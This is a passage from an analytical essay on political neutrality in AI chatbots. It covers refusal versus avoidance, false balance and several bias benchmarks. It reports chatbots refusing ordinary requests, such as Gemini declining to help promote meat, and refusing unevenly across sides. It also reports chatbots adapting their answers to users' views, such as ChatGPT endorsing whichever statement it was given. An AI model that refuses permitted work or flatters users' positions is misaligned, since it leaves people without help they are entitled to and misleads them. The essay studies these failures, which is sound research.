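A provider that wants to be neutral has to specify a public, a time and a question, such as American adults in 2026 on whether to create a single public insurer. It must also decide which positions to include. Stray suggests those that many people hold, or perhaps those with consequences for many people. These decisions require judgement because the goal of neutrality doesn't determine them. A Swedish student in Chicago, for example, belongs to two publics, and where two countries claim the same territory, choosing a public can mean taking a side in the dispute. Needing a reference point doesn't make neutrality meaningless, just as speed limits work well enough even though a car's speed depends on what it is measured against.

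### Refusing and avoiding

A provider could try to escape these choices by having its chatbot say as little as possible. Fisher and colleagues distinguish refusal, where the chatbot gives no answer, from avoidance, where it gives a related answer but doesn't directly address the question. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair to all viewpoints, but unhelpful and restrictive. Avoidance gives users some information, though it may confuse them. Both can do harm, for example if members of a minority ask about their legal rights and get nothing useful.

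A chatbot can decline to say whether abortion should be legal and still explain the law and the main arguments. The user then misses only the chatbot's opinion, whereas a refusal to discuss abortion at all also deprives her of the information she needs to form her own.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts an answer as a refusal if it takes no position, even if it explains both sides, so his high refusal rates do not mean that the chatbots said nothing. He tested six systems with scripted users who revealed their opinions on abortion, asked whether it should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Google's Gemma 4 took no position in any of its 900 answers, although it set out both sides at length when first asked. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to take a position 97% of the time with most users, but took one, sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative,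 in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives.

DeepSeek V4 Flash declined to answer 76% of the time. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its remaining answers averaged 0.1 for strong conservatives and as high as 8.2 for other users. Anyone who scored the refusals as moderate answers would have concluded that DeepSeek was fairly moderate. All six systems readily adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, which suggests that their reticence about abortion came from training or company policy rather than inability.

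Refusals create bias when they mainly affect one side. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It listed many harms for Christianity, but began its reply about Islam by declining to make a "blanket attack" on any religion, and then criticised particular laws and movements. The bias can also depend on the language and the user. Timoneda cites Urman and Makhortykh's (2025) finding that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, but 19% in English. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of all requests that came with a user biography, and 25.5% of those where the biography described a conservative.

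*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested models on pairs of mirrored prompts about international conflicts, shows that a model can refuse more often than another but with less bias. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of prompts, but in only 3.8% of pairs did it refuse one version and answer the other. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B refused half as many prompts, 10.6%, but refused only one version in 12.2% of pairs. More than half of Qwen's refusals were therefore one-sided, compared with about a tenth of GPT-OSS's.

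Refusing everyone equally removes this bias but makes the chatbot much less useful. Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately because a chatbot can look consistent by being equally cautious with everyone. To pursue neutrality, a chatbot can reasonably withhold a verdict on a question of values, but it should still give the arguments unless the request would be unacceptable from either side.

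### Whether an approximation is enough

Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. But this is a weak standard, because a provider that promotes one side for purely commercial reasons still meets it. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* suggests choosing between senses of neutrality according to the values that justify it. If a provider wants to be neutral in order to serve users fairly and respect their autonomy, those values favour equal treatment, which the provider can partly achieve and improve on.

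One answer can be more neutral than another even if neither is perfectly neutral. In a survey by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers got 0.12 more approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side. When the researchers told the model to write a paragraph for each side, the gap fell to 0.01.

Which model ranks as more neutral can depend on how much weight each measure gets. In Phan and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro framed opposing topics more evenly than Mistral Medium 3.5 (40.5% versus 31.1%) but was less helpful (72.8% versus 82.9%). Their retrained model did better than both on both measures, so it ranks above them whatever the weights.

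The impossibility arguments therefore rule out complete neutrality, neutrality of effect, and any claim to be neutral among everyone everywhere. A provider can still aim to give the opposing sides of a particular dispute comparable help, and get closer with each new model. Providers should not call a chatbot "neutral" without qualification, because users may then be less alert to the bias that remains. Governments should not demand complete neutrality by law. An early 2025 essay in City Journal warned that they would struggle to require neutrality because it has no universal definition. Worse, every provider would be breaking such a law, so officials could choose which ones to punish.

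## Where balance conflicts with accuracy and ethics

Treating opposing sides equally works well for the death penalty but badly for whether vaccines cause autism. Hall, writing in Free Systems, sorts political questions into those with overwhelming evidence, those with mixed evidence, and those that depend on competing values. No single rule, such as giving each side half the answer, suits all three.

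### Three kinds of question

Large studies in several countries have found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella. If a chatbot gave two paragraphs to each side of the question, a worried parent would wrongly conclude that scientists are divided. This is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one of them. It often comes from an honest wish to avoid bias, and interest groups can exploit it. Tobacco companies, for example, only had to make the safety of cigarettes look unsettled, not prove it. Adding a fact-check to the same article may not be enough, because readers can still be swayed by the false claim.

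*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect of raising the minimum wage on employment as an example of a question on which rival economic theories make opposite predictions. Higher labour costs should discourage hiring, but better-paid workers also spend more, which may sustain it. A good answer explains both effects, though not necessarily at equal length, and then describes the research. If most studies of small increases found few job losses, the answer should include that finding and how much less is known about large increases.

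Facts alone can't settle whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, because the dispute is about values. A fair answer therefore gives each side comparable space and arguments of comparable quality.

Recent models seem fairly resistant to false balance on settled science. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) assigned a model to argue for or against various claims. The model usually argued its assigned side when the claim was contested. But when assigned to support a false claim about the MMR vaccine, it argued against the claim in 97% of its messages. When assigned to argue that 5G phone networks damage health, it did so in only 7% of its messages, though it hedged in another 55%. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether users who voice doubts about science can push a model into false balance. None of the three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral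 families, gave way. Llama responded to the doubts with nearly three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus.

### Gemini, Hitler and Elon Musk

Google's chatbot did much worse in February 2024. Users asked Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Adolf Hitler. Gemini answered that it was not possible to say definitively and, according to Hall, left it to each individual to decide. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) describes another screenshot, in which Gemini answered that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. The pollster Nate Silver said he had reproduced the Hitler answer. The newspaper tried both questions a day later on the paid version of Gemini and could not reproduce either answer.

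Hall says Google quickly fixed the problem. The company was already in trouble because Gemini had drawn racially diverse Nazi soldiers and refused to draw white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*).

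Comparing harms to society is partly a value judgement, so Gemini's answer would have satisfied a rule that required balance on every such judgement. But balance on values is justified because careful, well-informed people disagree about them, and such people do not disagree about whether Hitler did more harm than memes. A chatbot therefore has to consider whether there is a reasonable dispute, not just whether a question asks for an opinion.

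### Who decides what is settled?

Hall calls it "enormously difficult" to decide which questions are factual and have settled answers. A provider that treats a settled question as open misleads its users, but closing a question too early suppresses a view that may turn out to be right. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began removing claims that the virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, after scientists and the US government began to take a laboratory origin more seriously.

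Political disagreement is also a poor guide to scientific disagreement. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) points out that a factual issue can become politicised, as climate change did, and that a political issue can stop being controversial. If a chatbot offered balance whenever two parties disagreed, a party could make any fact look doubtful by denying it.

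Hall wants companies to publish rules for when their models default to neutrality, when they assert a conclusion and how they handle uncertainty. Critics could then see the rules and challenge them, though disputes about particular questions would continue. A chatbot can also limit the damage from a wrong classification by giving its reasons and saying how confident it is. "Most virologists think X, for these reasons, but nobody has found the decisive evidence" is easier to revise than a flat denial.

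How much balance an answer needs also depends on what the user asks for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a system that evaluates answers by separate standards for factual questions, "should" questions, open-ended questions, requests to argue a position, and questions with false premises or loaded wording. If a user asks for an essay against the death penalty, the essay doesn't need a rebuttal at the end, but an answer to whether the death penalty should be kept needs to present both sides.

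### Questions that mix facts and values

Many political questions belong to more than one kind. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models and that Hall advises, describes in *Introducing NewsBench* how it gave four chatbots the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and the opposing statement that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with each statement without endorsing it.

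A chatbot can answer a question about voter ID laws by separating the facts from the values. It can report how many eligible voters lack an accepted form of ID, how often people impersonate other voters, and what happened to turnout in states that passed these laws, with only as much confidence as the evidence on each point allows. It can then explain that people who care most about easy access to voting tend to oppose the laws, while people who care most about public confidence in elections tend to support them.

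The facts may favor one side of a political dispute. If voter impersonation is very rare, one argument for voter ID laws is weak, and the chatbot should say so without inventing a weakness on the other side. Supporters can still argue that the laws reassure voters. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, by Hall, warns that some models present all sides so insistently that users may come away with no clear sense of what is going on.

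### Must a well-trained model lean left?

If the facts sometimes favour one side, an honest chatbot may look partisan. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) goes much further, arguing that models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest must lean left. AI companies train models to have these qualities as part of what they call alignment, so in Hagendorff's view, researchers who object to the lean are arguing against alignment itself.

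He argues that companies define harm according to progressive priorities. They train models to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, but their rules don't tell models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value more. Training for honesty teaches models to follow expert consensus, and so to contradict people who deny climate change or the efficacy of vaccines, denials he says are more common on the far right. He also cites research suggesting that people on the left are more open and reflective, and that left-led governments tend to have less inequality, lower military spending and better public health. He thinks true neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm.

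People on both the left and the right want to avoid harm. Opponents of abortion think it kills a child, and people who want longer prison sentences often want to protect future victims. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) write in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* that conservatives "fully acknowledge" care and fairness but put more emphasis than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity. Telling a model to be harmless gives it a position on abortion only after someone decides whose harm counts. Hagendorff shows that companies often interpret harm as progressives do, and concedes that one could imagine a "right-wing alignment" with broader values. If so, the models' left-wing lean results from the companies' choices and is not inevitable.

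He also makes little use of helpfulness in his argument. His central claim is that *harmless and honest* models must lean left, but a helpful model should assist conservative and progressive students equally well.

The research on people and governments adds little. Even if liberals reason more flexibly on average, that doesn't make them right about any particular tax. Low inequality and low military spending are outcomes the left already favours. A conservative might judge governments by economic growth and by whether they deter foreign enemies, and might rank them differently. Hagendorff acknowledges that the differences he describes are tendencies rather than universal patterns.

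His argument about honesty is stronger. If more people on one side reject the evidence on vaccines, an accurate chatbot will contradict that side more often, and its provider should accept this. But the conclusion doesn't extend to policy. Someone who accepts that human activity is warming the planet can honestly favour a carbon tax, nuclear power, or spending on sea walls.

### A "liberal tilt" from rights-focused text

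Neuman and colleagues also think the lean has understandable causes, but they attribute it mainly to what models learn from. They tested seven models in use in 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a dozen scales of political attitudes and a questionnaire about moral priorities. All seven ranked care first and fairness second. On the political scales, the models were on average 13% more liberal than their own estimates of a typical American. ChatGPT leaned furthest, at 34%, and Gemini had no measurable lean.

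The researchers suggest four overlapping causes: training text written mostly by urban, educated Westerners; human raters who reward inclusive answers; the dominance of liberal ideas in academic ethics; and companies' wish to avoid controversy. They attribute the result to training on "democratic, rights-focused discourse" and deny that it is an error. They compare it to Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own class, race or talents.

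The evidence for these causes is thin. Neuman and colleagues relied partly on the models' explanations of their own answers, though they acknowledge that such explanations are unreliable. They also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the later stages of training and found the finished version 11% more liberal on average. Most of that difference comes from one scale, on sexism, where the earlier version strongly agreed with every statement. Without that scale, the average difference is about 3%.

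The comparison with Rawls is also doubtful. His thought experiment removes the influence of social position, but text written by educated city-dwellers still reflects it. Explaining where a political lean came from doesn't show that it is justified.

### Does training for truth shift a model's politics?

Hagendorff's main experimental support comes from Fulay and colleagues, who worked with reward models. These models score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. The researchers trained three small Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions meant to elicit common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by other models. They removed the little political content they found in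 the data.

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. Left-leaning statements scored especially well on labour unions and renewable energy, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

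The main effect of political leaning was only 0.050 points in the left's favour, compared with 0.516 for three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. Reward models can use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that truthfulness accounts for most of the lean in finished chatbots.

It is also unclear whether truth caused the small lean. The researchers tested whether left-leaning statements were worded like true ones, and similar wording seemed to explain the result for only one of the four datasets. Pythia may have learned political associations earlier, in pre-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in reward models' values to that stage. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual.

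Later studies support parts of the finding and cast doubt on others:

- Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a bias towards left-leaning parties, strongest in larger models. They did not test truthfulness training.
- Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, trained four small models further on political or neutral text and gave them nearly 2,700 political tests. Neutral text shifted the scores about as often as political text did. Any extra training might therefore change a model's apparent politics, although random changes would not obviously favour the left in 11 cases out of 12.
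- *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models. Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left, but the measurements were often unstable, and the popular Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models.

Fulay and colleagues did not establish whether training for truth produces more bias than training for something else. Without that comparison, their experiment can't support the claim that training for truth inevitably produces bias.

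Lee and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's political lean follows the evidence. From leading economics and finance journals, they selected 878 findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and one side was right. They asked 20 models to predict each result. The models averaged 70.3% accuracy when the evidence favoured the interventionist side and 59.8% when it favoured the market side. The gap was 20.2 percentage points in health care but only 1.0 in trade.

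The researchers interpret this as ideological bias, but much of the gap could arise without it. A student who is unsure on a true-or-false exam, but knows that most of the answers are "true", will guess "true" more often and do better on those questions. The evidence supported the interventionist view in 57.7% of cases, and 59.5% of the models' predictions that matched either view were interventionist, so the models' overall lean was close to that of the published research. That lean still led to errors in many individual cases, and an honest adviser has to follow the evidence on the question at hand.

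These results count against Hagendorff's conclusion, because they show that honesty doesn't require a model to lean left. The market side was right 42.3% of the time, so an accurate model must often contradict the left. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the market side was right, by 0.9 and 3.3 points.

Hagendorff's explanation of the lean is also incomplete. He attributes it to the later stages of training, but Ceron and colleagues found left-leaning material at every stage they examined. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training left a model's internal partisan structure intact, which suggests that such training can change a model's answers without removing what it learned earlier.

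### Partisan judgements about accuracy and harm

Many conservatives doubt that companies apply words such as "accurate" and "harmful" fairly. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, complained in Stratechery in 2024 that Gemini wouldn't help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish. All of these are legal, and millions of people see nothing wrong with them. A company that classes them as harmful is treating one side's view of animals or the climate as a safety standard.

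Measures of accuracy can depend on similar choices that are easy to miss. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a study by the research group Just Facts, which asked four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit falsehoods from the left and the right. One asked how many US households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. Asking how many families struggle to afford food at some point in the year would produce a much higher figure. Both figures could be correct, so the choice of questions influences which side looks more mistaken.

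Companies also cannot assume that a chatbot's political lean results from accuracy. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a Forum AI test of more than 3,100 questions, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were biased, they favoured the left. Grok mostly favoured the right and made the most errors, in nearly 52% of its election answers.

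This conservative criticism is a good reason to have people from different political sides check what a company counts as false or harmful, but it doesn't make the safety of vaccines a matter of opinion. Hall argues in Forum AI's essay that nobody can judge a chatbot's accuracy by whether it agrees with them. That applies equally to progressives who treat a chatbot's agreement as proof of its honesty. Governments that now demand "truth-seeking" models face the same problem.

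### Limits on balance

Some views should not get equal treatment. Ceron and colleagues warn that giving every opinion the same chance to flourish could extend to defences of Nazism. Thompson, who accuses Google of progressive bias, agrees that comparisons such as Gemini's are absurd and offensive. Hardly anyone on either side of the debate wants chatbots to present genocide as a reasonable policy. Chatbots can still explain why Germans voted for Hitler and how Nazi propaganda worked, because asking how an atrocity happened isn't asking for a defence of it.

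The agreement covers only clear cases, and a provider could stretch the limit to exclude ordinary opponents. Thompson reports that Gemini described effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, as a violent ideology. A provider can reduce this risk by basing the limit on what someone advocates, such as killing civilians because of their religion, and by applying it equally whoever the victims are. Even then, people who agree that no one should defend atrocities disagree about whether the bombing of Hiroshima was one, and a chatbot should present both sides of that question.

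## How balance is defined and measured

Once a provider has decided that a question calls for balance, someone has to check its chatbot's answers before anyone can fairly blame the provider for failing or trust its claim to have succeeded. Companies, political scientists and journalists have devised several checks since 2025. These are based on different ideas of a neutral answer, so a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

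Earlier researchers mostly asked chatbots to agree or disagree with a list of political statements, then used the answers to place each model on a left–right scale, as they would a person. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight freely downloadable models and 14 languages, warns that one pass through the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, does not reliably estimate a model's position. Even a reliable score would not show whether the model was neutral because, as Stray and colleagues note, nobody has argued that the zero point of such a test is neutral, and a quiz with different statements would have a different zero. Few people ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires anyway. Most want explanations, essays and advice, so newer tests examine written answers.

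### Anthropic's paired requests

A paired-prompt test gives a model two requests from opposing political positions, such as one for a persuasive essay in favour of the death penalty and one for an essay against it, and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Some prompts ask for essays, stories or jokes, while others ask the model to assess the evidence for a position or to say whether it would support that position.

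Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers as even-handed if they were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%. Anthropic regards these four as roughly level. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

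By this measure, a chatbot is neutral if it helps both sides equally well, which is close to Patten's standard of equal treatment. Each essay can be as partisan as the user wants. However, the score doesn't show which side got the weaker answer. A chatbot that gives conservatives the weaker answer in 6% of pairs gets the same 94% as one that gives each side the weaker answer in 3%. Amayuelas and colleagues, who used Anthropic's grading instructions in their study of languages, added a measure of direction. They rated how much each answer refused or hedged, then subtracted the rating for the answer supporting a policy from the rating for the answer opposing it. A positive result means the model refused or hedged more when asked to argue against the policy than for it.

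Anthropic also counted how often models refused and how often they acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged it most, in 46% of answers, compared with 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4. Whether a high figure is good depends on the request. A counterargument improves an answer to a question about the death penalty, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay may not want one. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

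Claude ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, which tells it to be politically balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences can affect the results. Phan and colleagues tried a 2026 version of Anthropic's instructions on Claude models and found that they made its framing of the two sides more consistent but reduced its helpfulness by about as much. The test also deals mainly with American politics, and because it mostly evaluates single answers to short prompts, it would miss a slant that emerges over a long conversation.

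### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI starts from a list of faults. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five kinds:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- repeating the user's political stance in stronger language;
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own;
- emphasising one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one;
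- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI prepared about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The angrily conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control." GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored each response from 0 (no bias) to 1.

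OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had bias scores as high as 0.107 and 0.138, and the two GPT-5 models it tested scored about 30% lower. The models stayed close to OpenAI's standard on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on angry ones. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero, so a small positive score is not necessarily a failing.

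A chatbot is neutral by this measure if it avoids all five faults. This is stricter than Anthropic's test in one respect, because a chatbot could write excellent essays for and against the death penalty and still lose marks for volunteering that it opposes executions. But OpenAI's grader scores each answer separately, and some bias is visible only when someone compares two answers. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques that can tilt an answer, such as presenting one side's most embarrassing supporters as typical of it, and argue that each use may be defensible on its own.

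OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for instance, up to 1% of those could be biased. A service that gave a billion answers a day could produce up to 100,000 biased ones without exceeding OpenAI's estimate. By October 2026, the company had not added results for newer models to its report.

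### Whether companies can grade themselves

Both companies use their own models to judge what counts as biased. Hall objects to this in Free Systems because a model with a political slant may fail to detect it, just as partisans rarely think of themselves as biased. He also reports that AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about which answers are slanted. Even if the graders were accurate, he adds, the public would have little reason to trust them, because the companies would still be grading their own work.

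To address the first worry, Anthropic repeated part of its test with other graders. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But graders can agree and still be wrong, since two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most about Llama 4. Claude failed pairs of answers in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly better argument, while GPT-5 sometimes passed them. The graders had the same instructions but applied different standards, so part of Llama 4's low score comes from the choice of grader. That choice could also affect the rest of Anthropic's ranking, where only eight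 points separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from GPT-5.

Crude favouritism seems unlikely, since Anthropic's grader scored two rivals slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test. Phan and colleagues ran the prompts on newer models in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. OpenAI published example questions and a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which gives outsiders much less to work with. Hall's objection is therefore stronger against OpenAI's results than against Anthropic's.

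### What readers perceive

Hall's alternative is to ask the public. With Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University, he put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, two at a time and without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains the procedure, as does Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. People said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and which way the bias ran. The researchers averaged 180,126 of these judgements to give each model a score for perceived slant. A model is neutral by this measure if people, on average, don't see it as favouring either party.

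*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see neutral coverage as biased against their side, could explain only the Republicans' ratings.

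OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second, although it advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. On a scale where negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats, OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and people thought it favoured Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and people thought it favoured Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither on 21. When the researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had the strongest left-wing slant, and only Gemini lacked a noticeable one.

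Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers they saw as unslanted than to answers they saw as slanted, even if the slant was towards their own party. This could be partly circular, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. However, when the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the resulting answers less biased, better and more trustworthy. That result is harder to explain this way, because the instruction changed the answers themselves.

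The neutral answers used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", so a chatbot might score well by sounding judicious while still choosing its facts selectively. Hall also concedes that an accurate answer may strike people as partisan and that an answer they find neutral may be wrong, so he does not want companies to rely on perceived slant alone. Harrison reports that Hall considers such surveys too expensive to run regularly and thinks AI cannot yet predict their results. A company may also replace a model before it finishes surveying 10,000 people about it.

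### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that opposing groups approve of equally, chosen from the answers where neither group's approval can rise without the other's falling. They call this maximum equal approval. They want to exclude answers that seem unslanted to everyone but satisfy nobody, as a refusal to discuss the death penalty might.

Let s₁(x, y) be the average approval that one side gives to answer y when the request is x, and let s₂(x, y) be the other side's. Both run from 0 to 1. Some answers are plainly inferior, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain after discarding these form what economists call the Pareto frontier, written P(x). The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

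y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

In a study published in May 2026, the researchers applied this definition to 20 American disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Averaged over the 20 issues, five of the eight kinds of answer scored as follows.

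| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

The definition requires more than equal approval, because otherwise a rude answer that scored 0.10 with both sides would count as perfectly neutral. The balanced answers and Grok's have the same approval gap, 0.01, but both sides approve of the balanced answers more, by 0.08, so Grok's are not on the frontier. GPT-5.4's default answers are on the frontier because liberals approve of them more than of the balanced ones (0.72 against 0.69), but their gap is 0.12. The one-sided answers are also on the frontier, with much wider gaps. The balanced answers are therefore the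 neutral choice, since they have the smallest gap of those on the frontier.

The researchers applied the rule to each issue separately, so these averages only illustrate it. The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer won on more than 15%. Grok's default answers reached the frontier on one issue out of 20 and never won.

On average, people approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their side, which matters to a provider worried about losing users. Approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, a loss of about 8% for each. The drop was larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who object to the other side appearing at all. One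 participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

These results seem to contradict Hall's finding that people rate unslanted answers above those that favour their own party. The participants' views about fairness may explain the discrepancy. When asked whether an answer was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, they rated answers that took their own side about the same as balanced ones, which scored at most 2% lower. If Hall's raters judged fairness the same way, they would have counted some answers that favoured their own side as unslanted and rated their quality highly. People may want neutral answers but be poor at noticing when an answer isn't neutral.

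OvertonScore, which measures how many of the public's perspectives an answer represents, always rises when the answer includes another. Under maximum equal approval, an added perspective can lower an answer's rating if it annoys one group or makes the answer tedious. People can still approve of an inaccurate answer. Stray and colleagues expect each side to disapprove of misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. Their definition also gives each side equal weight whatever its size. They defend this as a way to protect minorities, though someone must first decide which minorities count as a side.

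The experiment identified only the best of eight answers. Better ones may well exist, since approval from either side rarely exceeded 0.70 and both balanced and default answers drew complaints. Angry questions also led to answers with lower approval, and OpenAI likewise found more bias when its questions were angry. A chatbot that looks neutral on politely worded questions may therefore do worse with real users.

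### Thirty words on abortion and tariffs

The Washington Post used a simpler standard, counting an answer as balanced if it contained arguments from both left and right. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) reported how six newer models answered the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. The newspaper told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

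In a newspaper's test of AI chatbots, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Grok 4.3 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave left-only answers 7% of the time and presented both sides in the rest. A chatbot marketed to conservatives also gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. But the newspaper had asked every question five times to check for consistency, and the proportions stayed fairly stable.

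The word limit drew the most criticism. Anthropic told the newspaper that Claude usually has more room to give context and that few people use it the way the test did. Thirty words are just enough for a balanced answer. This one takes 25: "Opponents say executions risk killing innocent people and cost more than life imprisonment. Supporters say some murders deserve death and that executions may deter others." Gemini gave similarly balanced answers almost every time. But an answer that short can either explain one position or name two, a tradeoff that ordinary questions don't impose.

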